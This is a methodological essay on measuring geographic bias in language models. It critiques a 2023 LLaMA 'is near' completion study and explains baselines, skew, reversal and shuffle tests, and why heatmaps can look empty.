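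The "near" counts cut the random error roughly in half, while the "and" counts barely improved on it. The co-occurrence counts did only slightly better than the "and" counts, so the "near" completions contain information about location that the co-occurrence counts lack. This is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than most of the correlations.

The rebuilt map is still rough, with an error of 751 km, about the distance from Albany to Detroit. The improvement on random was smaller within census divisions (32%) than for the whole country (48%), so the counts are better for locating a city's part of the country than its place within that part. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the remaining error to sparse counts, since LLaMA never named most cities after most others. They don't explain how they dealt with a count of zero, which has no reciprocal, or how they combined the two directions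 when, for example, LLaMA named New York after Albany more often than Albany after New York.

The method also had help, because the calculation in Bhandari and colleagues' pseudocode starts with the known cities at their true coordinates and the remaining city at their average, somewhere in the middle of the country. A guess at that position would be off by more than 1,000 km on average, so the counts for "and" and "far from", with errors of around 1,400 km, were practically useless.

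The second row of the table shows the results of asking LLaMA for distances directly, with sentences to complete such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is". Its answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances, and maps rebuilt from them had less than half the error of maps rebuilt from the "near" counts. LLaMA therefore has more information about where cities are than its "near" completions reveal, and a city's absence from those completions doesn't mean that the model lacks its location.

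### Is this geographic awareness?

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models are "genuinely" geospatially aware and that patterns in the training text don't fully explain the results. As evidence, they report that distance affects the models' completions more after "near" than after "and", while co-occurrence and text frequency affect them less.

For co-occurrence the difference is tiny, 0.24 against 0.26. The researchers argue that even the 0.24 after "near" is to be expected, because cities that are close together occur together more often in text. They cite Tobler's first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant ones. They call the correlation between distance and co-occurrence positive, but the value they report is −0.20, and their argument depends on the correlation being negative.

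The correlations don't support this part of the argument. If distance were the only link between co-occurrence and the "near" counts, their correlation would be about 0.07 (−0.20 × −0.33), but it is more than three times that.

The researchers correlated the counts with each factor separately. Their published figures are enough for a rough joint analysis, using a partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities are related when a third stays fixed. Let a be the correlation between distance and the counts, b the correlation between distance and co-occurrence, and c the correlation between co-occurrence and the counts. With co-occurrence held fixed, the correlation between distance and the counts is

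(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

For distance, the formula gives −0.30 after "near", only slightly weaker than the original −0.33, and −0.07 after "and". Distance therefore still has an effect after "near", as the researchers believed. But swapping distance and co-occurrence in the formula gives 0.19 for co-occurrence after "near", so co-occurrence has an effect too. Of two cities equally far from the prompt city, LLaMA tended to name the one that web text mentions more often alongside the prompt city. Such a preference could produce geographic bias, although the formula is crude and some of the 0.19 may reflect an effect of distance that rank correlations miss.

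The text measures are also imprecise. CC100 is a substitute for LLaMA's training text, much of which came from the same archive of web pages but which also included books and Wikipedia. A count of "Albany" combines every Albany. Errors like these usually weaken correlations, so the training text could have more influence than the correlations in the table indicate. Holding an imprecise measure fixed also removes only part of the influence of what it measures.

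Sentence co-occurrence may be the wrong measure, because it counts "Albany beat Boston" the same as "Albany is near Troy", whereas a model could learn specifically which names follow "is near". The table of word sequences that Derungs and Purves used contained only statistics of this kind, yet the pairs they extracted with "near" were closer together than random pairs. A better check would count how often the training text links each pair of cities with "near", then test whether the model still names close cities when the text never links them that way. LLaMA's accuracy with distances in kilometres suggests that it has learned more than which names follow "near", although it may have memorised some distances from the many web pages that list them.

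The example sentences also raise doubt about the claim that LLaMA understands "near". They pair cities that are close together, so a model could continue the pattern without using the word's meaning, and a made-up word might work just as well. The model would still have to identify a close city, so this doesn't weaken the evidence that it has geographic knowledge.

The strength of the objection depends on which examples the "and" prompts contained. The researchers describe only one procedure, which pairs each example city with its closest neighbour on the list. If they followed it for every phrase, the "and" prompts contained pairs like "Dallas and Fort Worth", and LLaMA still named places all over the country. The word "near" itself would then explain the closer answers it produced. The "far from" prompts would have contained false statements such as "Dallas is far from Fort Worth", which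 might be another reason those counts followed no clear pattern. If the "and" prompts instead used unrelated pairs, the examples could account for the whole difference between "near" and "and". Separate results for prompts without examples would help settle this.

The experiment gives good evidence that LLaMA's completions contain geographic information and reasonable evidence that the word "near" prompts the model to produce it. It doesn't establish that the model has a concept of nearness independent of phrases in its training text.

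### Why four maps cannot rank regions

The published heatmaps cannot show which regions of the United States the model is biased toward. They cover four prompt cities, one each in New York, Texas, Montana and California, and none in the Southeast or the Midwest. A map for "near" should be brightest around its prompt city, so printing the map for a city in Georgia instead of the one for Havre would have moved a hotspot from Montana to Georgia without any change in the model.

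Counts from all 93 cities would be a better start, but Bhandari and colleagues published no map that combines them. Such a map would also depend on which cities were in the prompts. The researchers used roughly two cities per state, so they asked about Montana as often as about much more populous states, and the "near" completions would put far more points in Montana than its population would suggest.

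### Later tests

The researchers released their code, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the completion test on models from 2024 to 2026. The findings therefore apply to one fairly small base model from early 2023, and it is unclear whether they hold for the far more capable models now in use.

Later papers cite the study for different conclusions. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) presents it as a success, in which models gave closer cities for "near" and more distant ones for "far". *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) lists it among earlier tests of spatial knowledge and reasoning. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) cites it as evidence that models' abilities are uneven and that they have trouble with distance and direction. The coordinate errors give some support to this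 last reading, but the results for "near" don't.

The closest recent test is in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, which asked models with up to 8 billion parameters whether pairs of British electoral wards were close or far apart. It set the boundary between close and far at 47.76 km, the average distance between the wards. The models did moderately well on multiple-choice questions. On yes-or-no questions they were inconsistent, often failing to answer both a question and its opposite correctly. Their answers didn't improve even when the question included the relevant measurements and defined the boundary. *GeoBenchmark*, by Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues, also uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the distance and direction between wards.

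These tests are relevant to whether models understand "close", but they can't replace the completion test in a study of bias. The researchers supply both places in every question, so the tests can't measure whether a model names famous cities and leaves out small towns.

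## Measuring which cities are central and which are peripheral

Ranking cities requires a table of completions for many prompt cities. Each row is a prompt city A, each column is a named city B, and each cell is P(B | A), the probability that a model names B after "A is near". Bhandari and colleagues collected such a table for their 93 cities but didn't report how often LLaMA named each city overall.

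This invented example illustrates the calculations. Four cities lie along a straight road. Metro has 2,000,000 people and is at kilometre 0, Midtown has 200,000 at kilometre 60, Smallville has 20,000 at kilometre 80, and Farburg has 20,000 at kilometre 400. Every completion about one city names one of the other three.

| Prompt city | Metro | Midtown | Smallville | Farburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
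| Metro | – | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Midtown | 90% | – | 8% | 2% |
| Smallville | 70% | 28% | – | 2% |
| Farburg | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| **Naming share** | 55% | 34.5% | 8.25% | 2.25% |

A city's naming share is the average of its column, counting the blank as zero. For Metro this is (0 + 90 + 70 + 60) / 4 = 55%. Because of the blank, no city in this table could have a share above 75%. With 93 cities, the maximum would be almost 99%.

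Some completions name no place, and others name a town that isn't on the list. These still count in the total, so the shares of the listed cities add up to less than 100%. Leaving them out would raise every listed city's share and hide how often the model named somewhere else.

A plain average also gives every prompt city the same weight, as if equal numbers of people asked about Metro and Farburg. If each resident asked about their own city, 89% of the prompts would be about Metro. Metro's share would fall from 55% to 9% and Midtown's would rise to 72%, because a completion about Metro can't name Metro. Equal weights suit a study of how a model treats places, but population weights are better for studying what its users see.

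### Observed share divided by expected share

Metro is by far the largest of the four cities, which may partly explain why its share is as high as 55%. Each city's share therefore has to be compared with a baseline, the share it would have if only the stated factors mattered. The skew is the observed share divided by the baseline share. A city is central if its skew is above 1 and peripheral if it is below 1.

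The simplest baseline for "near" assumes that a model always names the closest city. Metro's closest neighbour is Midtown, Midtown's is Smallville, Smallville's is Midtown and Farburg's is Smallville. Midtown and Smallville would therefore each make up 50% of the answers, and Metro and Farburg would never be named. By this standard the model names Metro far too often, and the skew is infinite because Metro's baseline is zero.

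Another baseline gives each candidate a weight equal to its population divided by its distance from the prompt city. For Smallville, the weights are 2,000,000 / 80 = 25,000 for Metro, 200,000 / 20 = 10,000 for Midtown and 20,000 / 320 = 62.5 for Farburg. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 71.3%, 28.5% and 0.2%, which is close to the model's 70%, 28% and 2%. Doing the same for the other three prompt cities and averaging the columns gives Metro a baseline share of 64%. The model's 55% is below this baseline, with a skew of 0.86.

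Both baselines belong to one family, in which a candidate's weight is

population^a / distance^b.

The exponents a and b set how much population and distance matter, respectively. If both are zero, every other city is equally likely. As b increases, the closest city's share approaches 100%. The table shows the predicted shares for five members of the family.

| Baseline | Metro | Midtown | Smallville | Farburg |
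|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other cities equally likely | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Closest city only | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 / distance | 18.0% | 40.8% | 36.9% | 4.2% |
| Square root of population / distance | 46.6% | 39.5% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Population / distance | 64.2% | 32.7% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| **Observed** | 55% | 34.5% | 8.25% | 2.25% |

Whether each of the four cities counts as over-named or under-named depends on the baseline. Replacing population with its square root, in the last two baselines, is enough to change Metro from under-named to over-named and Smallville from over-named to under-named. Anyone who reports that a model favours large cities therefore needs to state how often they expected the model to name those cities, and why.

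A skew near 1 can hide differences between the model and the baseline. With a baseline of population divided by distance, Midtown's skew is 1.06 because two differences mostly cancel in the average. The model names Midtown after Farburg 30% of the time, nearly three times the expected 10%, but after Metro 80% of the time, below the expected 92%.

Ratios are also unstable for places that a model seldom names. Farburg's skew is about 5 by the same baseline, the highest of the four, although its observed share is less than two percentage points above the prediction. If the table came from 100 completions per prompt city, Farburg's share would represent nine of 400 completions. A count of nine is compatible with a true average from about 4 to 17, so the true skew could be as low as 2.4 or as high as 10. Reporting the difference in percentage points beside the ratio helps readers avoid overinterpreting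 it.

### A measured effect of population

The square root in the table is an arbitrary choice, but there is evidence that a place's prominence in a model's answers rises more slowly than its population. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages and recorded which countries' answers the models gave. The questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", have answers that depend on the country but didn't name one.

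Their measure of regional bias, like skew, divides an observed share by an expected one. The expected share is roughly equal for countries that share a language, with an adjustment for answers that several countries have in common. By this measure, the Spanish answers over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

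Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the scores with the number of people who speak the language in each country. The logarithm of that number explained 41% of the variation in the scores, while the number itself explained only 14%. A country with ten times as many speakers as another scored about 0.19 higher, on a scale where 1 is neutral. A hundredfold difference, like the one between Metro and Smallville, would add only 0.38.

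The direction of the bias depends on the baseline here too. The researchers conclude that models favour populous countries, which is right if each country deserves equal weight. If answers should be proportional to population, a country with ten times as many speakers should appear ten times as often. The models name many large countries far less often than that, so the same answers would show a bias against them.

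These questions were about laws and measurements in whole countries, so the figure of 0.19 doesn't apply to the cities models name after the word "near". The finding still gives reason to doubt that a baseline strictly proportional to population describes what models do.

### Which baseline for which purpose

The closest-city baseline suits a tool that has to find the nearest town, for instance when someone needs a hospital. It is too strict for ordinary writing, where a place can be "near" a city that isn't the closest one.

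A baseline that weights every place equally suits questions in which no answer is better than another. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models with 100 prompts that forced a choice between regions. Some models kept picking a particular region even when the prompt stated that the options were equivalent, a preference that nothing in the question justified. The bias scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5, both now old models. But Troy is a better completion of "Albany is near" than Fresno, and an equal baseline would count a model's preference for Troy as bias.

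A baseline from human text uses the places that writers name after "near". It shows whether a model exaggerates the writers' habits, but it can't reveal a bias that the model and the writers share. If web pages mention the San Francisco Bay Area more than its population and location would explain, the baseline does too, and the skew is close to 1.

A baseline for geographic bias must include both distance and population, and its parameters a and b still have to be chosen. One method is to pick the values that best fit the model's completions. The baseline then accounts for the model's general preference for large or close cities, and the remaining differences show which cities it names more often than others of similar size and position. This is the right comparison for a claim about regions, such as that a model neglects the Southeast.

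The same method can't show that a model favours large cities too much, because it uses the model's own preference as the baseline. Testing for that requires exponents from another source, most obviously human uses of "near". If the best value of a is 0.5 for human text and 0.9 for the model, the model gives size more weight than people do.

Population and distance only approximate how useful a city is as a reference point. A state capital, port or university town may be useful for reasons other than its population, and driving time may matter more than kilometres. Adding such factors makes a baseline more realistic but also leaves less of the skew unexplained. A baseline that included how often each city occurs in web text might explain nearly all of the skew, yet most people would call a model biased if it named a city only because the web mentions it so much. A factor belongs in the baseline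 only if it is a good reason to name a place, and that is a judgement about what the completions are for.

*Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026) examines which cities models treat as typical of a category. How well a model's ranking matches reality depends on the distribution used for comparison, so the study states three separate population targets. Studies of nearness could do the same, preferably choosing the baselines before looking at the completions. A skew that appears against several defensible baselines is much stronger evidence than one that appears against only one.

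### The reversal test

The reversal test compares P(B | A) with P(A | B). It seems to avoid the need for a baseline, because the distance between two cities is the same in both directions. In the example, the model names Metro after Smallville 70% of the time but Smallville after Metro only 15%. Some asymmetry is normal, since people also prefer a larger place as the reference point, but a ratio of nearly five to one appears to show a strong bias toward Metro.

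The problem is that the probabilities in each row must add up to 100%, so a city's probability also depends on the prompt city's other neighbours. Smallville and Farburg have the same population, yet the model completes a Farburg prompt with Smallville 10% of the time and a Smallville prompt with Farburg 2% of the time. Farburg has no close neighbours, so even a city 320 km away can get a fair share of its completions, whereas Smallville has Midtown only 20 km away. A 1 / distance baseline, which ignores population, predicts an even greater asymmetry, 36% against 5%.

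Psychologists met a related problem in studies of similarity. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, reviews models that separate how close two items are, which is the same in both directions, from how prominent each one is. In one of them, the similarity choice model, the probability of answering B when shown A is

P(B | A) = w(B) s(A, B) / T(A).

For cities, w(B) would be B's prominence and s(A, B) the closeness of A and B. T(A) is the sum of w × s over all the possible answers for A, so it is large when A has close or prominent neighbours. Dividing the formula for one direction by the formula for the other gives

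P(B | A) / P(A | B) = [w(B) / w(A)] × [T(B) / T(A)].

Closeness cancels, as the test intends. But the result still mixes the prominence of the two cities with the competition around them.

The table of completions alone can't separate a city's prominence from its closeness to other cities. Dividing Metro's prominence by ten and multiplying its closeness to every other city by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. In an experiment where people identify items, they can match an item with itself, and those answers help fix the scale. "Metro is near Metro" isn't a useful completion, so researchers again need a baseline that takes closeness from a real map and assumes how it declines with distance.

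The assumption may also fit the data badly. Suppose closeness is 1 / distance. After Smallville, the model names Metro 2.5 times as often as Midtown although Metro is four times as far away, so Metro's prominence would have to be ten times Midtown's. After Farburg, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 2.4. A single prominence value per city can't reproduce both rows.

Asymmetry in direct ratings is a cleaner sign of prominence than asymmetry in completions, because a high rating for one pair doesn't force a low rating for another. Johannesson had six people rate, on a 20-point scale, how similar one country was to another, using nine countries and both orders of each pair. A model with one prominence value per country fit the ratings with an average error of 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a symmetric model, which assumed the order made no difference. The prominence model has more adjustable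 values, so it would fit somewhat better in any case, but it still did at least as well as the symmetric model when Johannesson estimated its values with about 15 of the 72 ratings missing.

The reversal test is still useful if one compares the observed ratio with the ratio a baseline predicts. For Metro and Smallville, the observed ratio is 4.7. Population divided by distance predicts 10.4, so the model is less one-sided than that baseline. A baseline of 1 / distance predicts 0.5, which would mean naming Smallville in response to Metro more often than Metro in response to Smallville. The test gives information about individual pairs that naming shares don't, but it depends on the baseline just as much as they do.

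### Shuffling to find regional patterns

The evidence for a regional bias is that cities with low skews lie close together more often than chance would explain. The skews of individual cities aren't enough to show this, because some cities will have low values by chance or for local reasons, and a few of them will probably be neighbours.

To check whether a regional pattern could be due to chance, researchers can randomly reassign the skews among the cities many times and recalculate the region's average each time. Suppose twelve southeastern cities in a study of 93 have an average skew of 0.7. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give those twelve cities an average of 0.7 or lower, chance is a poor explanation for the apparent neglect of the Southeast, but if 300 do, an average that low is not unusual under random assignment.

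In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to correct two measures of geographic bias. They studied decision models, which choose from a list of labels instead of generating text, and asked whether the models' mistakes cluster in certain parts of the world. In one task, the models labeled everyday photos using the image, the coordinates where it was taken, or both.

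One of their measures, spatial self-information, is high when the pattern of right and wrong answers around a location would be unlikely in a random arrangement. The raw measure also depends on accuracy, and a model that is wrong almost everywhere has a high score regardless of where its mistakes are. Wongso and colleagues therefore calculate the score S twice, once with the answers in their real locations and once after shuffling them:

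corrected score = S(real locations) − S(shuffled locations).

The shuffled data contain the same number of mistakes as the real data, so the subtraction removes the part of the score that comes from accuracy alone. If the mistakes are spread at random, the corrected score is zero on average.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. KnowLine-31B-Gen1 had a raw score of 36.5 when it was given the photos and 394 when it was given only the coordinates, so its mistakes seemed more than ten times as clustered with coordinates alone. After correction, the scores were 21.9 with the photos and 9.0 with the coordinates. Most of the raw score of 394 arose because the model could hardly ever guess a photo's subject from its coordinates. Wongso and colleagues treat even the corrected scores for coordinates as uninformative, since the models barely did better than chance.

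The comparison was more meaningful when the models were given the photos. Four decision models with downloadable weights labelled 63% to 64% of the photos correctly, compared with 50% for an older classifier trained specifically for the task. But they were also more uneven, with corrected scores between 19.5 and 28.2, against 5.9 for the classifier.

They used the same single shuffle for every model, which makes the models comparable but doesn't show how much the shuffled score would vary between shuffles. A study of naming would need many shuffles to measure how unusual its result is.

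A shuffle test for regional bias has to move the skews between locations. Moving the named cities between prompts instead, so that an answer about Smallville goes to Farburg, tests whether the answers depend on the prompt city, as they should for "near". That shuffle barely changes the naming shares, because each city still appears as often as before.

Shuffling also can't correct a bad baseline. If the baseline overestimates how often small towns should be named, regions with many small towns will have clusters of low skews, and these will pass the shuffle test even though the baseline caused them. Shuffling only among cities of similar size would reduce this problem. A baseline that uses straight-line distance could similarly be wrong for a whole group of mountain cities.

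The boundaries of the regions also matter. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the modifiable areal unit problem, in which a statistical result can change with the size and shape of the areas used to calculate it. Suppose a map treats Metro, Midtown and Smallville as one region. The region's observed share is 97.75%. The closest-city baseline predicts 100% and population divided by distance predicts 99.6%, so the skew is 0.98 by either one. The two baselines give completely different predictions for Metro, but the regional map would not show this.

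### Naming, rating and accuracy

The term "geographic bias" is used for three separate measurements: how often a model names a place, how it rates the place and how accurate it is about the place. A low naming share therefore doesn't imply a low rating. A model might almost never name Farburg and still describe it favourably, or constantly name Metro as a place to avoid.

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as the residents' average intelligence, morality and attractiveness. The researchers supplied the coordinates, address and surroundings of every place, so the results don't show which places the models would have named.

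The baseline for ratings is much simpler than for naming. Manvi and colleagues argue that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, give random ratings or refuse to answer. As a control, they asked about things that hardly vary from place to place, such as residents' body temperature, and the models' ratings showed little shared geographic pattern. On the sensitive topics, the models tended to agree, giving low ratings to much of Africa and parts of the Middle East and South Asia. The ratings rose with the local infant survival rate, which the researchers used as an indicator of living conditions. The highest correlation was 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of intelligence.

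Their bias score is

B = ρ × MAD × a²,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and the indicator of living conditions, MAD is the ratings' average distance from their mean, and a is the fraction of questions that the model answered. The models of that time differed widely. Averaged over five topics, the score was 0.54 for Gemini Pro and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Newer models have the same problem. Wongso and colleagues used the same score in November 2026 and found that all six of their decision models gave poorer places lower ratings on all five topics. They used infant mortality instead of survival, so in their results a negative score means lower ratings for poorer places.

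Their results also show that the score can understate bias when a model's ratings differ little between places. In a test with 500 place names, the intelligence ratings of a model called Jev-1.14 had a correlation of −0.90 with infant mortality and an average deviation of 0.70. It answered every question, which gives a score of −0.63. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the correlation was −0.62, the average deviation 0.10 and the answer rate 0.88, which gives a score of about −0.05. GPT-6 Luna looks almost unbiased because it rated nearly every place close to 5. But the small differences between its ratings still tended to put poorer places lower, which would matter to anyone using the ratings to rank places. Summaries of which places models name have the same weakness, since a small average skew could still follow wealth or region closely.

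Uneven accuracy means that a model makes more mistakes about some places than others. In their review, Liu and colleagues cite a test of 20 language models on World Bank figures, in which error rates were 1.5 times higher for countries in sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America. The baseline for this measure is an equal error rate everywhere.

A model can have accurate information about a place and still not name it. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish what a model can answer from what it defaults to when a question doesn't specify a place. For example, a model may be able to describe Indonesia's laws, yet give the American answer to a legal question in Indonesian. Greater accuracy didn't remove this tendency. When questions named the country, the more accurate of the strong models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

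The measurements can also affect each other. If a model wrongly places Farburg close to Metro, that error raises Metro's naming share. Researchers would have to measure naming share, ratings and accuracy for the same cities, ideally including small ones, to find out whether under-named cities are also the ones that a model rates low or gets wrong.

### The core and edge of a region

"Central" has another meaning in studies of regions without official boundaries, where a place is central if most people agree that it is in the region. Most people agree that the high peaks around Zermatt are in the Alps, so the peaks are part of the region's core. People disagree about the foothills, which puts them at its edge. A village in the core of the Alps can still have a naming share of zero.

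In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) mapped the core and edge of such regions in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They divided each area into squares of 20 by 20 km. For the centre of each square, they asked the models in one prompt whether the point was inside the region, and in another for a score from 0 to 1. To compare two models, they divided the area that both included by the area that at least one included, so 1 means identical regions and 0 means no overlap.

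For the Alps, pairs of models had an overlap of 0.53 to 0.60. They agreed on the central arc and differed at the edges. For Kashmir, a disputed territory, the overlap was as low as 0.23. GPT-4o and Gemini had an overlap of 0.64 there, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.25, so they largely agreed on which squares to include but not on how strongly each one belonged. For the Sahara, where the researchers tested only GPT-4o and DeepSeek, the overlap was 0.23.

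Agreement was highest, at 0.79 to 0.87, on the division between Northern and Southern California. Karimi and colleagues attribute this to how often people discuss the two regions. The question was also easier, since every square had to be in one or the other and its latitude usually determines which. Only California had a human survey for comparison. For the other regions, the researchers could compare the models only with each other, and models trained on similar text may agree because they share the same errors. For the same reason, one model's completions are a poor baseline for another's. Comparing them can show that two models differ in how often they name Smallville, but not which model is biased.

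Their method has an advantage over completions for studying neglected places because it produces an answer for every square of the map, including squares whose towns a model would never name unprompted.

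## What an empty area on the heatmap can mean

An area stays blank on a heatmap of completions if the model never names its towns. Suppose someone has a model complete "[city] is near" for many US cities, maps all the cities it names, and finds almost no colour between eastern Montana and Minnesota. This gap may suggest that the model neglects the northern Great Plains.

An empty area on the heatmap reflects a bias in the model only if it is a coverage gap, meaning that the model doesn't name places there even though they would be correct answers. A low population, the choice of prompt cities, the mapping software and the sampling settings can also leave an area empty, so it makes sense to check these before looking for a cause in the model.

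### Few people and few prompts

An empty area on the heatmap can mean that few people live there. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, North Dakota had 11.3 people per square mile in 2020, South Dakota 11.7, Montana 7.4 and Wyoming 5.9, compared with 93.8 for the whole country. Together the four states have 1% of the US population on 11% of the country's land. If a model named places exactly in proportion to their population, points would be about eleven times as sparse in these states as in the country as a whole, and this part of the map would look nearly empty without any bias.

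Mapping the skew instead of the count removes this effect. Suppose the baseline predicts that 1% of 46,500 completions, or 465, will name a place in these four states. If 430 do, the skew is 0.92 and low population explains most of the blank area. If only 50 do, the skew is 0.11 and there must be another cause.

A thinly populated area can still have many places to name. The U.S. Census Bureau's guide *North Dakota* lists 401 places in the state, 357 of them incorporated cities. Huber (2025) told the state legislature that 303 cities have fewer than 1,000 people. A circle with a 50 km radius in North Dakota contains about 16 incorporated cities on average, so "Bismarck is near" has many correct completions, though most are tiny cities.

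An area on a map of "near" completions can also be blank because nobody asked about that part of the country. Circles with a radius of 100 km around the 93 prompt cities in the 2023 study would cover less than two-fifths of the contiguous United States, even if none of them overlapped. If "near" means within 100 km, a model that always used the word correctly would leave the rest of the map blank. Correct answers about Havre, Montana, for example, would add no points in North Dakota, which is over 400 km away.

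Drawing these circles on the map shows where an empty area is uninformative. Researchers can then add prompt cities inside such an area, such as Bismarck, Minot and Williston. If points appear around them, the choice of prompts caused the gap.

### Names that never reach the map

An area on the heatmap can be empty even if the model named a place there, because the software that maps the names can misplace or miss them. If the model completes a prompt as "Bismarck is near Wilton", the nearby Wilton is a North Dakota city of fewer than 1,000 people, about 40 km north of Bismarck. Software that picks the most populous Wilton would probably put the point in Connecticut, more than 2,000 km away. "Glendive is near Beach" is also a reasonable completion, since Beach is a North Dakota town about 60 km from Glendive, Montana, but a program might treat "Beach" as an ordinary word and miss it.

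Good average accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. *Are We There Yet?* (2020) evaluates software that finds and locates place names. It reports that the best system scored over 0.91 out of 1 at finding them and located them with fairly small errors using a simple rule based on population. But it limits this success to well-edited text about prominent places. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which another system, based on a neural network, failed in most of the southern and western United States outside several major cities.

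Asking a language model for the coordinates can also leave an area empty, because the model may put places in the wrong location. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille asked models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. Some Mistral and Llama models seemed unable to write negative longitudes, so they placed towns in Brittany, which is west of the Greenwich meridian, the same distance east of it. The same error would put Bismarck, North Dakota, in Mongolia, and it could affect every city in the contiguous United States, since they all have negative longitudes.

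Researchers can measure these losses by writing a sentence such as "Bismarck is near Wilton" for each of North Dakota's 357 cities, running the sentences through the software, and counting how many points land in the right place. If half are missing, the map would show only about half of the times the model names these towns. No language model is involved in this test, so the losses can only come from the software.

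The points may also be on the map but invisible. A heatmap usually spreads each point into a soft patch, adds up the patches and sets its brightest colour to the highest total. If the brightest area has 2,000 points and the scale has ten equal steps, with the lowest transparent, any area with fewer than 200 points looks empty. On a logarithmic scale, an area with 150 points would be about two-thirds of the way to the brightest colour. Spreading the points can also hide a real gap, for example by extending the colour from Fargo over the countryside around it. Printing the number of points in each area avoids both problems.

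### Names lost in sampling

The top-k limit of 100 that Bhandari and colleagues used can also keep a town off the heatmap, and which towns it removes depends partly on spelling. If the first token of "Wilton" is "Wil", that token may make the top 100 because Williston and Wilmington start the same way, while the first token of an equally obscure town with an unusual name does not. Researchers can detect this by repeating the sampling without the limit or by looking up the towns' probabilities directly.

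The sampling temperature of 0.9 also affects rare answers more than common ones. A token that is 250 times less probable than the most probable one at a temperature of 1 becomes about 460 times less probable at 0.9.

The number of samples limits what an absence can show. If a model names a place with probability p, the chance that the place never appears in 500 independent completions is (1 − p)^500, which is 5% when p is about 0.6%. A place that never appears could therefore still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 3,000 completions to have a 95% chance of seeing a place with a rate of 0.1% at least once.

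An empty area is much better evidence that a model rarely names places there than a single missing town is for that town. Suppose each of the 16 small cities around Bismarck has a 0.1% probability of being named in a completion. Each has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 completions, but the chance that none of the 16 appears is only about 1 in 3,000. An empty area there would therefore suggest that their combined probability is well below 1.6%.

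### Not knowing and not naming

If the area is still empty after these checks, the model may lack information about the towns, or it may have that information but name other places. Completions alone don't show which is true, because Wilton is absent from them in both cases.

The simplest test is to ask the model directly which state Wilton is in, what its coordinates are, or which larger city is nearby. Even a wrong answer can show that the model has some information about a town. The French coordinates with the missing minus sign were wrong, but a model could hardly have produced the right number of degrees by chance. Decoupes and Guille also tried to recover locations from the models' internal numerical representations of each town. They fitted a simple linear formula on 100 of the 1,000 municipalities and tested it on the other 900. This method works even for small models that don't follow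 instructions well enough to write coordinates.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer a more systematic way to separate information a model lacks from information it has but fails to produce. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer, either alone or followed by a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they could ask where Oasis played its first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

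GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. The difference between storage and recall was greatest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed this gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5.

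Missing information was much more common in small models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Missing information is therefore a more plausible explanation for a blank area on a map made with a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 than for the same blank on a map made with a leading model today.

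The direction of a question about nearness also matters. Writers usually locate a small place by a larger one, so a model might complete "Wilton is near" with Bismarck but not complete "Bismarck is near" with Wilton. Calderon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. The reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

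Those questions each had one right answer, so a model that didn't give it had failed. "Bismarck is near" has many right completions, and a model that answers "Mandan", which is larger than Wilton and just across the river from Bismarck, may also have been able to name Wilton.

Drawing more samples doesn't always reveal what a model has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers supplied it, the classifier scored it above every wrong answer.

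Their measure of knowledge is easy to adapt to towns. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

For Bismarck, researchers could pair each small town within 50 km with a town of similar size several hundred kilometres away, then compare the probabilities the model gives them after "Bismarck is near". A K near 0.5 would be no better than guessing. A K close to 1 would mean that the model has the information even if none of the nearby towns ever appears in its completions. Some names are more common than others, so it would be better to first divide each town's probability by its probability when the prompt names a distant city, such as Atlanta.

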